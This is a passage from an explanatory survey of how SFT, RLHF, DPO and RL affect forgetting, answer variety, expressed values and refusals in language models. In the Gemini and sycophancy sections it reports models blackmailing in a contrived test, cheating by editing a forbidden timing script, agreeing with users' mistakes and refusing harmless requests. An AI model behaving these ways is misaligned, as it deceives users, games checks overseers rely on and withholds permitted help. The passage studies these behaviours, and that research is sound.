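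The evidence about reinforcement learning's effect on instruction-following is harder to interpret. IFEval scores rose during Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, but that stage included constraints like those in the test, so the rise is weak evidence about forgetting. Reinforcement learning can also cause damage, as when it lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score of Pyatkin and colleagues' Tülu model.

### RL's Razor

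Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, studied forgetting more systematically. They trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, with the same prompts for supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

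A short or gentle training run will cause little forgetting with either method, so comparing one run of each could mislead. The researchers therefore trained dozens of models with different settings. They measured old abilities with six benchmarks, including IFEval, and plotted the best scores that models trained with each method could keep at each level of skill on the new task. As models improved at the new task, those scores barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT, most sharply when the new task was mathematics. Larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, faced the same trade-off when trained with SFT on chemistry.

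Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under both methods. The best was the KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the finetuned model $\pi$, averaged over prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[\text{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

This is useful in practice because a developer can calculate it during training without testing any old ability.

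The strongest evidence for the link comes from a network small enough to train to completion hundreds of times. It first learned to classify pictures of handwritten digits and of clothes. Further training covered only the digits, and any answer with the right parity counted as correct. For a picture of a 4, the network could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Reinforcement learning rewarded all of these equally, while one SFT dataset labelled every even digit "0" and every odd digit "1". Forgetting meant getting worse at recognising clothes. A curve based only on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2=0.96$), and models trained by either method fell on the same curve. The amount the network's weights changed was a much poorer predictor, with $R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.58.

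In the language models, $R^2$ was 0.71. That is still a strong relationship, but it leaves more than a quarter of the variation unexplained.

Further experiments suggest that forgetting depends on the answers a model learns to give, whichever algorithm teaches them. For the digits, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which correct labels required the smallest change from the original network. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on answers from a network already trained with reinforcement learning caused about as little forgetting as the reinforcement learning had.

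A further experiment tested whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it trains on the model's own answers or because it makes wrong answers less likely. On the chemistry questions, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. A method that trained on both right and wrong answers from other sources behaved like supervised finetuning. This suggests that training on the model's own answers is what reduces forgetting.

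### Why on-policy training stays close

The theoretical argument concerns tasks on which an answer is either right or wrong. Let $S$ be the set of right answers to a prompt, and let $q$ be any policy that gives only right answers. Then

$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=\text{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid S)\big)-\log \pi_0(S)$$

Here $\pi_0(S)$ is the total probability that the original model gave to right answers, and $\pi_0(\cdot\mid S)$ is the original model's distribution with the wrong answers removed. The last term is the same for every $q$, so the divergence is smallest when $q$ keeps the right answers in their original proportions. Sampling from the model and keeping only the right answers produces that distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the closest policy that is always right.

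The three explanations of the Moon landing from earlier, A, B and C, had original probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. If a program accepts only B and C, reinforcement learning moves the model towards 83% B and 17% C, at a divergence of 1.2 from the original model. SFT on an even mix of B and C ends at a divergence of 1.5. SFT on demonstrations that all use C ends at 3.0, even though all of the resulting model's answers are correct.

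The proof assumes a mathematically convenient family of policies, but neural networks generally do not belong to such a family. It also uses KL divergence in the opposite direction from the formula that best predicted forgetting. This difference may matter little in practice, since the proof's version predicted forgetting in the digit network almost as well ($R^2=0.93$).

A bigger problem for applying the result to RLHF is that a reward model gives graded scores. With the earlier rewards of 0, 1 and 3 for A, B and C, the best policy diverges from the original by 0.7 at $\beta=1$ and by 2.4 at $\beta=0.5$. At $\beta=0.5$, RLHF moves further than SFT on the even mix. RL's Razor therefore does not guarantee that RLHF will forget less than SFT.

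### What changes inside the model

A benchmark score can fall because the model has lost an ability or because it now answers in a format the test doesn't expect. Examining the model's internal representations can help distinguish the two. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how models represented Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training, using a measure that equals 1 when the relations between paragraphs are unchanged. For models with similar skill on the new task, it was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT.

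Shi and colleagues looked for recurring patterns in the models' internal activity, called features. SFT quickly added many specialised features, while reinforcement learning made smaller changes that continued throughout training. They identified a small set of features that were more active when the reinforcement learning model solved problems the base model got wrong. Suppressing these features made the model worse on a range of tasks, and strengthening them in the base model made it better. These results are stronger evidence that the features affect performance than a difference in activity alone would be.

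In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, which move information between tokens. They trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on science questions with SFT, then trained the resulting model further with reinforcement learning. They searched for the heads each model relied on to answer the questions. The SFT model still used about 52% of the heads the original model relied on, and the reinforcement learning model used about 68%.

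Those percentages partly reflect chance. The SFT model relied on 46% of all its heads, so a random selection of that size would include about 46% of the original ones. The corresponding figure for the reinforcement learning model is 51%. SFT therefore kept only 6 percentage points more of the original heads than chance would predict, while reinforcement learning kept 17 points more. Since reinforcement learning started from the SFT model, it may have brought back into use some heads that the SFT model no longer relied on.

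Rojas Nunez and colleagues also found that the reinforcement learning model kept more of its old abilities than the SFT model, even though its KL divergence from the original model was larger. This seems to conflict with RL's Razor, but both results could be right. Rojas Nunez and colleagues describe measuring the divergence on the tests of old abilities, while Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new task. The Rojas Nunez study covers a single model and one new task.

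### When RLHF caused the damage

InstructGPT is the best-known example of forgetting under RLHF. After PPO training, the models did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including the reading tests SQuAD and DROP, the everyday inference test HellaSwag, and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this kind of loss an "alignment tax".

They reduced it with the extra pretraining term mentioned earlier:

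$$\gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\phi(x)\big]$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the weight of the pretraining text. The term reduced the performance drops on all these benchmarks and raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's score, though the model still scored below GPT-3 on the reading tests and translation. Labellers liked the answers about as much as before.

A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. Ouyang and colleagues raised its coefficient to 100 times the usual value, which sharply reduced the reward but did not repair the losses on SQuAD and DROP. One likely reason is that the penalty pulls the policy towards the SFT model, so it cannot restore what SFT had already damaged. It also applies only to the prompts used in RLHF, whereas the pretraining text covers much more of what GPT-3 had learned.

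## Does RLHF make answers less varied?

RLHF can make a model's answers less varied. In the main controlled comparison with SFT, RLHF clearly reduced variety in summaries, but the researchers found no meaningful difference on general instructions. SFT often reduces variety too, and in some recent models it did so more than the preference training that followed. Researchers call the problem mode collapse, meaning that a model keeps giving one or a few of many reasonable answers.

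### The text-davinci-002 dispute

The best-known early description of reduced variety is *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by a researcher writing as janus, which examined text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's instruction-following models. When asked "Are bugs real?", the model repeatedly replied that there was no one answer to this question, and it gave many of the tokens a probability above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the base model davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

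Sampling at a higher temperature didn't produce useful variety. At 1.4 the answers about bugs barely changed, and at 1.9 they became incoherent. The model also returned to its stock answer after interruptions. When janus rewrote the second sentence to suggest that people who believe in bugs mistake shadows for substance, the model still produced the same final sentence, word for word.

The post's title originally ended with "due to RLHF", which was wrong. According to OpenAI's public index of its models, text-davinci-002 was trained with SFT on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7, with no reinforcement learning. Before the error was found, janus had discussed the behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had questioned the RLHF claim.

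OpenAI did use RLHF for the next model, text-davinci-003, according to Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported that this model did not settle on 97. Across four random-number prompts, the base model's choices were not consistently more spread out than those of the two finetuned models. This is weak evidence in RLHF's favour because it covers only a few prompts, and the follow-up also acknowledges that GPT-4's technical report showed more concentrated probabilities after RLHF.

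RLHF may also have affected text-davinci-002 indirectly. Jan Leike said that the highly rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few from base models, if any. If some of those models had been through RLHF, SFT could have reproduced their lack of variety. The follow-up post calls this doubtful because text-davinci-003 did not show the same collapse, but that model came later and cannot have written the samples. Even if no RLHF model was involved, filtered SFT, which uses only top-rated samples, can concentrate a model on highly rated answers much as reinforcement learning does. To identify the cause of the collapse, researchers therefore need to know who or what wrote the training answers and how the developers selected them, as well as the last training step.

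### Varied words, similar answers

The writer gwern raised another objection in the comments on the follow-up post. The post measured how evenly a model spreads its probability over the next token, which can miss sameness in whole answers. OpenAI researchers once trained a model to write text with positive sentiment, and its stories kept ending in wedding parties. If such a model had two equally likely wordings at each of ten points in a story, it could write 1,024 different texts, all about the same wedding. A second model might choose between a comedy and a tragedy at the first word and then follow a fixed script. Its tokens would be much more predictable on average, but its two stories would have less in common.

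In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) measured token-level and answer-level variety after each training stage in a controlled set of models. They found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently, so a claim that one stage "causes collapse" is incomplete unless it specifies the level of variety.

Kirk and colleagues measured the variety of whole answers by having their models summarise the same Reddit post 16 times. The RLHF model's summaries were much less varied than the SFT model's, both in word sequences and in meaning, as measured by embeddings. The two models' summaries were about equally varied in their logical relations to one another, as measured by entailment. The same pattern appeared in a second family of base models, OPT, at several sizes.

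RLHF made summaries of different posts only slightly less varied. Best-of-16 sampling was at least as varied across posts as SFT on the word and embedding measures. Best-of-16 selects answers with the same reward model, so selection alone can't explain RLHF's drop in variety. Something about training on the reward model's scores caused it.

Kirk and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty, expecting it to keep the policy closer to the more varied SFT model. It lowered quality, as they expected, but it also lowered within-prompt variety. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, because a large enough penalty should return the policy to the SFT model. Perhaps the trained policies were some way from the theoretical optimum.

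In initial experiments on general instructions, the variety of answers did not differ meaningfully between RLHF and SFT. The researchers suspected that their metrics were part of the reason, since these suit answers of about a sentence. RLHF's longer answers also complicated the comparison, and training the SFT model on text-davinci-003's answers may have hidden a difference. These results are therefore poor evidence that RLHF leaves answers to instructions varied.

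### Which stage removes the most variety?

Later studies have followed open models through each stage of training. The table shows what percentage of the base model's variety in meaning remained. The Olmo 3 figures come from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* and are averages across 15 tasks. The Tülu 3 figures, calculated from results in Zhang, Yu and colleagues' *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), cover only poems, so the two families' levels are not comparable.

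| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL with verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | 93 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 46 | 24 | – |

SFT removed the most variety in all three models that went through it. DPO then cut Tülu's remaining variety roughly in half. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model (RL-Zero) removed very little, but its rewards were mostly for checkable answers. On creative writing, RL-Zero kept almost all of the base model's variety, but its stories were no better than the base model's, while a judge preferred the two finetuned Olmo models' stories more than 97% of the time. These results don't show what RLHF in the strict sense would have done.

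The difference between Think and Instruct probably comes from their SFT data. Two teacher models wrote the answers for Think, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT model, so this second round of SFT raised variety from 38% to 62%. In a smaller test of the same idea, *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) found that finetuning on synthetic data from several sources limited the loss of variety.

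Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, show that SFT has no built-in tendency to narrow answers. They measure variety by the collision probability $C$, the chance that two independent answers to a prompt match, or more generally their expected similarity. They prove that

$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the target answers and $q$ the model's. The divergence on the right is the forward one that SFT minimises. As SFT brings the model closer to the target distribution, the model's variety must approach the target's.

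In one study, researchers finetuned four instruction-tuned models on people's answers to three large surveys. Before this finetuning, three of the models had collision probabilities (the chance that two sampled answers match) 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level. With enough data, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models' solutions were initially more varied than people's, and SFT made those models less varied. When SFT reduces variety, the usual cause may therefore be that developers use demonstrations that are too narrow or too few.

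Some of the lost variety was also worthless because it consisted of wrong answers. On MBPP, a coding test, correct answers accounted for only 38% of Olmo's drop in variety; the rest came from fewer kinds of mistakes. On IFEval, they accounted for 83%, so the models had mostly lost correct ways of following the instruction.

### Why preference training narrows answers

A reward model scores each answer separately, regardless of what else the policy writes. If one joke scores slightly higher than every other, the policy scores highest by telling that joke to every user. Developers sometimes want this consistency. A model that assigns a claim an 80% chance of being true should say "probably" every time, rather than "yes" to four users and "no" to the fifth. The same tendency is a defect when users ask for a random number or a short story.

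The low values of $\beta$ in common use also make the model strongly favor answers that only a small majority of people prefer. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) puts these values between 0.01 and 0.1. If 60% of people prefer one of two answers that the reference model gives equally often, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$ gives that answer about 98% of the time.

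However, RLHF doesn't always make answers less varied. The effective number of answers is one divided by the collision probability. For the three Moon-landing explanations, this number is 1.8 in the reference model. At $\beta=1$, RLHF's optimum raises it to 2.9 by moving probability from the common bad answer to two rarer, better ones. At $\beta=0.5$, the best answer gets most of the probability, and the effective number falls to 1.3.

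Zhang and colleagues trace part of the narrowing to the people who label preference data. Psychologists have long found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. If labellers reward typical text for its own sake, the learned reward is roughly

$$r(x,y)=\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+v(x,y)$$

where $v(x,y)$ is the answer's real quality and $\alpha$ the weight labellers give to typicality. Putting this into the formula for RLHF's optimum gives

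$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\;e^{\,v(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Two equally good answers keep their original probability ratio unless the bias is present, which raises that ratio to the power $\gamma$. To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers compared helpfulness ratings within 6,874 pairs of answers that labellers had rated equally correct. The more typical answer tended to get the higher rating, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model used to measure typicality. With $\alpha=0.57$ and $\beta=0.1$, $\gamma$ is 6.7, so a joke that was twice as likely as another equally good one becomes about 100 times as likely.

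That last figure is only an illustration, since the estimate used per-token likelihoods while the formula uses the likelihood of a whole answer. The evidence for a bias is also incomplete, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity. Clear writing may well be more predictable, in which case labellers were partly rewarding real quality.

Stock phrases can also come directly from training examples. Asked for stories beginning "Without a goodbye", one model wrote three in a row about a woman named Elara who had vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a similar cliché, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

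### Recovering variety

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, needs no training. For example, instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five, with a probability for each. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking directly. With Tülu after DPO, it raised the variety score for poems from 10.8% to about 30%, compared with 45.4% for the base model. Much of the base model's variety was therefore still available after training.

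Human raters also judged the results more varied, though for jokes most of the benefit came from asking for several at once. On a scale from 1 to 4, raters scored the variety of jokes at 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. The basic version of the method lowered quality somewhat, but less in larger models.

The method may work because models can describe a range of answers better than they can sample from it. According to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models asked to choose evenly among options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts, the preferred option's logit led by more than 14, which makes that option over a million times as likely as the next at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature to 2 would still leave it about 1,100 times as likely, which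 helps explain why a higher temperature added so little variety to text-davinci-002's answers.

After heavy one-sided training, prompting may not fully recover the answers a model no longer gives by default. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism over collectivism. SFT, DPO and RLHF all narrowed the models' default answers and made it harder to prompt them for the other side's answer. In the RLHF and DPO runs, a weaker KL penalty made this worse, as theory predicts. The models mostly failed to recognise which answer matched the other view, and they rarely refused outright. Further SFT on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost ability and largely preserved the default answers. The main experiments used unanimous preference labels, so the effect is probably smaller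 in ordinary training.

Developers can also change the training itself. *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) changes the SFT loss to encourage variety where a token has several plausible alternatives. After reinforcement learning, average mathematics scores were 2.06 points higher than with ordinary SFT for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and 1.20 points higher for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. *Diverse Preference Learning* proposes a modified preference-training objective, soft preference learning, which produced more varied answers than the standard one.

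Some training methods are meant to preserve diversity, but gains on the usual metrics may overstate how much variety they keep. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) found that the emotional arcs and openings of stories still became more uniform in a model trained with such methods.

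## Which stage sets a model's expressed values and safety behaviour?

In most models researchers have followed through training, SFT largely set the opinions the finished model expressed. Most refusals of harmful requests also seem to begin with SFT. Later preference training or reinforcement learning can still change both, sometimes by a lot, and even when nobody intended it to.

### How SFT moves a model's stances

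Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured a model's values by the positions it takes when users ask for an opinion. "Should we stop immigration?" calls for a judgement, while "What is the current immigration rate?" does not. They selected 550 questions of the first kind, 50 on each of 11 topics, from prompts that people in 75 countries had written. The model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. A model's value on topic $T$ is the average of these estimates:

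$$v_\phi(T)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{X}_T,\;y\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,p(\text{support}),\;p(\text{neutral}),\;p(\text{oppose})\,\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{X}_T$ is the set of questions on the topic. The drift during a training stage is the value at the end minus the value at the start. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications by hand and agreed with 92% of them. Refusing to answer counts as neutral, which affects several of the results.

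The team ran SFT on four base models: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. They trained each model on either WildChat, which contains real conversations between users and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic tasks answered by text-davinci-003.

WildChat and Alpaca pushed models in different directions. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers by 38 percentage points, and that share came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised the neutral share by 1 point and the supportive share by 15. These changes match the stances in the datasets. Bhatia and colleagues classified the training examples closest to their questions and found that 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

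In a sample of 500 of WildChat's neutral examples, 62% resembled refusals and only 38% discussed more than one side. The model trained on WildChat had therefore probably learned to decline many of these questions.

Neither dataset was meant to teach political opinions, so this is good evidence that ordinary SFT data can teach them without anyone noticing. It is weaker evidence that values come from SFT rather than RLHF, because OpenAI had used RLHF on both models that wrote the answers, and SFT may have passed on those models' stances.

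### The value gap in preference data

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They used PPO with a separately trained reward model (RLHF in the strict sense), DPO, and SimPO. SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference model. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and trains the model to score the preferred answer higher than the rejected one by a fixed margin.

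They concluded that preference training caused "minimal to no" drift, and attributed this to the small value gap in the preference data, meaning the distance between the stances of the preferred and rejected answers in a pair. If GPT-4o rates one answer 10% supportive, 80% neutral and 10% opposed, and the other 20%, 70% and 10%, the gap is 0.14. For two answers that take firmly opposite sides, it is 1.41. Most pairs in both datasets had a very small gap. The answers differed in length, tone or style, so a model could learn which was better without learning anything about immigration.

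"Minimal" is too strong for some of the results. After training on UltraFeedback, support for action on climate change rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO. Support for immigration rose by 18 points with SimPO, more than the 15 points Alpaca had added during SFT. Preference training still moved stances less than WildChat did.

The measure may also miss some of the data's effect, because it captures the size of the gap within each pair but not its direction. A thousand pairs with small gaps will have little effect if half favour each side, but they could add up if nearly all lean the same way. The UltraFeedback results hint at such a lean. The share of neutral answers fell by between 5 and 24 points on all three tabulated topics and with all three methods. If many of those neutral answers were refusals, training on UltraFeedback may have made the models answer more often.

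### A test with opposed answers

To test whether the data or the algorithms limited the drift, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with a large value gap. For each of 9,453 prompts, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. In one condition the supporting answer was always labelled as preferred, and in the other the opposing answer was.

The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of answers that took the preferred stance. All results are for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

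| SFT data | Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Immigration | Support | 0 | 53 | 15 |
| WildChat | Immigration | Oppose | 8 | 46 | 2 |
| WildChat | Abortion | Support | −1 | 84 | 43 |
| WildChat | Abortion | Oppose | 1 | 90 | 0 |
| Alpaca | Immigration | Support | 7 | 28 | 6 |
| Alpaca | Immigration | Oppose | 37 | 26 | −2 |
| Alpaca | Abortion | Support | 11 | 41 | 14 |
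| Alpaca | Abortion | Oppose | 35 | 68 | 7 |

DPO can overturn the stances that SFT produced. Bhatia and colleagues say its effect is partial when the preferred stance was rare to begin with. That description fits the result for immigration but not the one for abortion, where opposition rose by 90 points.

They also conclude that PPO largely preserves the values from SFT, and credit its KL penalty. That holds for the model trained on WildChat, but PPO moved the model trained on Alpaca a long way when the preferred answers opposed the topic. On economic and social policy, opposition rose by 54 points with PPO and 31 with DPO, and PPO produced the larger rise on 8 of the 11 topics. This result may rest on a single model, because the published drifts for the Qwen and Llama models trained on Alpaca are identical in every entry, so one set is probably a copying error.

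The KL penalty had the same coefficient in all these runs, so it can't fully explain why PPO barely changed the WildChat model. Sampling may also contribute, since a model that mostly declines to take sides seldom produces an opposed answer for PPO to reward. Weakening the penalty did increase PPO's drifts, however.

The ranking of the algorithms is also uncertain because DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. Each learning rate followed published recommendations, but DPO's larger effect may come partly from its higher rate.

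In DPO, a smaller $\beta$ allows the policy to move further from the reference model, although Bhatia and colleagues write in *Value Drifts* that it keeps the policy closer. Let $h$ be the amount by which training raises the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, relative to the reference model. DPO fits the data by making $\sigma(\beta h)$ equal to the share of people who prefer that answer. If the share is 90%, $\beta h$ must be 2.2, so $h$ is 22 at $\beta=0.1$ and 4.4 at $\beta=0.5$.

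Bhatia and colleagues report that experiments with different values of $\beta$ support their account. This could be consistent with the formula if the runs stopped well short of the optimum. The labels in the synthetic data were unanimous, so no finite $h$ fits them perfectly and the policy keeps changing as training continues. At the first step the DPO gradient is proportional to $\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ can change the policy more early on. The drift would then depend on how long training lasted and would not show that a small $\beta$ anchors the model.

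### The Gemini study

Evidence from much larger models points the same way as *Value Drifts*. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, an informal report by Engels, Conmy, Chughtai and Nanda (2026), compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had been through only pretraining and SFT. The researchers made the SFT-only versions by training the pretrained models on Gemini's own SFT data. They then tested both versions on several kinds of behaviour:

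- how often the model made the wrong choice in a written dilemma about alignment, and how often it seemed aware of being in a test
- how often it refused harmless requests that looked harmful, and how often it answered harmful ones unsafely
- how often it cheated when asked to speed up an algorithm, with a timing script it was not supposed to edit
- how often various unwanted behaviours appeared in its reasoning and answers on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users.

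They also ran ODCV, a published benchmark. The researchers were surprised that the SFT-only and production models had "remarkably similar" scores across the tests. They attribute most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to pretraining and SFT together, but don't name the exceptions. They also warn against extending the result to other model families or future versions of Gemini.

Readers of the report raised some fair objections. One was that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be weak, in which case the result would be evidence about one company's training but not much evidence about what reinforcement learning can do. Another reader asked how much of the behaviour was already present after pretraining, which the comparison can't show because it doesn't include scores for the pretrained models. Two models with similar average refusal rates may also refuse different requests.

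A third question was what counts as SFT. If a model already trained with reinforcement learning wrote some of the SFT answers, the production model's own reinforcement learning may have had little left to change. A follow-up report, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026), shows that Gemini inherits traits from the model that writes its SFT answers.

The follow-up examined two odd traits of Gemini: doubting that the current year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The researchers took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on answers from different teacher models. Both traits appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers. They did not persist with Olmo's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, or with answers from two other Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM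 5.1. The prompts and the pretrained model were the same, so the difference came from the teacher's answers.

About 7% of the prompts had an answer that mentioned a date. The confusion about dates went away when the researchers replaced Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's, but not when they deleted the prompts. They saw the same pattern for blackmail with the 5% of prompts that involved role-play. Apparently the answers left after deletion carried enough of the trait to preserve it. A third trait, expressing distress after repeated criticism, hardly depended on the teacher, so not every trait passes from teacher to student in this way.

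SFT may be the best stage for altering a behaviour, as Google DeepMind concluded from the Gemini result, even if the behaviour did not originate there. A developer could use reinforcement learning to give a trait to one model and SFT to pass it to the next, which the researchers list among their takeaways.

### Refusals come mostly from SFT, but later training can remove them

Some developers deliberately use SFT to teach refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), from OpenAI, describes a method in which a reasoning model reads the safety policy and writes an answer that follows it. A judge model discards unsafe answers. SFT then trains the model on the remaining answers without showing it the policy, so that it learns to apply the policy from memory. When a full answer would breach the safety limits, the model may give general guidance that stays within them. Reinforcement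 learning then refines the behaviour learned in SFT.

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) report the clearest experiment on what happens to refusals after SFT. They took a partly pretrained OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained it further, finetuned it on 100,000 examples that included refusals, and then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. In the version whose further pretraining used ordinary web text, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell after DPO by an average of 32.2 points across three tests, and by 51.9 points on one of them, XSTest.

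Bhatia and colleagues also used UltraFeedback and reported little drift, although Lu and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times lower than theirs. The results likely differ because a pair of answers can be close in political stance but far apart in willingness to help. UltraFeedback gives higher ratings to helpful, informative answers, so training on it can make a model refuse less often without favouring either side of a debate. The value gap therefore depends on the behaviour being measured, and a dataset that leaves one behaviour intact may damage another.

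Refusals also fell under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. When Lu and colleagues used it to train the SFT model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points, although the task had nothing to do with safety.

The experiment mainly tested whether pretraining affects these losses. A second version of the model was trained on 500 million tokens of safety-related text at the end of pretraining, in place of the web text. After SFT, the two versions scored within about a point of each other on refusals, instruction-following and general ability. But the second lost only 24.0 points during DPO and 6.1 during the arithmetic training, a difference that could not have been predicted from the scores after SFT.

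However, the model that kept more refusals also refused more harmless requests. The protection also shrank to about half a point when the same amount of safety text followed 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, which is closer to how developers train real models.

Pretraining can also affect behaviour directly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding more documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data cut a model's misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened the effect but did not remove it.

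Other work shows later stages adding caution or changing it unevenly. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) traces Tülu 3 8B's suppression of answers to sensitive cultural questions to the DPO stage. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that safety-focused reinforcement learning made reasoning models safer than SFT on a safety dataset did in nearly every risk category. *Mood Matters* (2026) found that whether Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models refuse a harmful request depends partly on its grammar. This weakness was present after SFT. DPO and reinforcement learning then reduced or worsened it depending on the sentence type, with no clear trend.

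### When does a later stage change behaviour?

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, is the best-documented case of preference training changing behaviour for the worse. It more than doubled in Olmo 3 7B during DPO, as an earlier section described, and OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because of it in 2025. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a formula for when preference training increases sycophancy. The formula applies to any behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't.

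Let $p$ be the probability that the reference model shows the behaviour on a given prompt. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the answers that show it, and $m_0$ the average over those that don't. At RLHF's optimum, the probability of the behaviour changes by

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0$$

The change is zero if the reward treats the two kinds of answer alike ($m_1=m_0$), or if the reference model always or never shows the behaviour. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and every sycophantic answer scores 0.1 higher than every honest one. A model that is sycophantic half the time becomes sycophantic 73% of the time, while one that starts at 1% rises only to 2.7%. A larger reward gap can offset a low starting rate. If sycophantic answers score 0.5 higher, the second model rises to 60%.

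Reward models often score replies that agree with a user's mistake above replies that correct it. Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer, collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-N sampling made an SFT model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest, as the formula predicts. A PPO-trained version of the model was also more sycophantic than the SFT one.

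The formula reconciles much of the evidence about SFT and later training. Standard preference data barely distinguish between political stances, so $m_1$ and $m_0$ are close and the stances from SFT mostly survive. The synthetic data did distinguish between stances, and the model's stances changed. Preference data that reward helpfulness favour answering over refusing, so refusals fall. Gemini's results would also fit the formula if its later training seldom favoured either side of the tested behaviours, or if SFT had already produced the behaviour that this training would have led to. The published comparison does not show which explanation is correct.

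The formula does not explain the arithmetic experiment, because it describes the prompts used in training, and no arithmetic problem offers a choice between refusing a harmful request and answering it. Training on arithmetic changed parameters that refusal also depends on, so the loss of refusals was a side effect, a form of forgetting. Checking a preference dataset for value gaps would not have predicted this loss, so developers also need to retest refusals after each later stage, including stages unrelated to safety.

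## What happens when a policy is trained on a flawed reward model?

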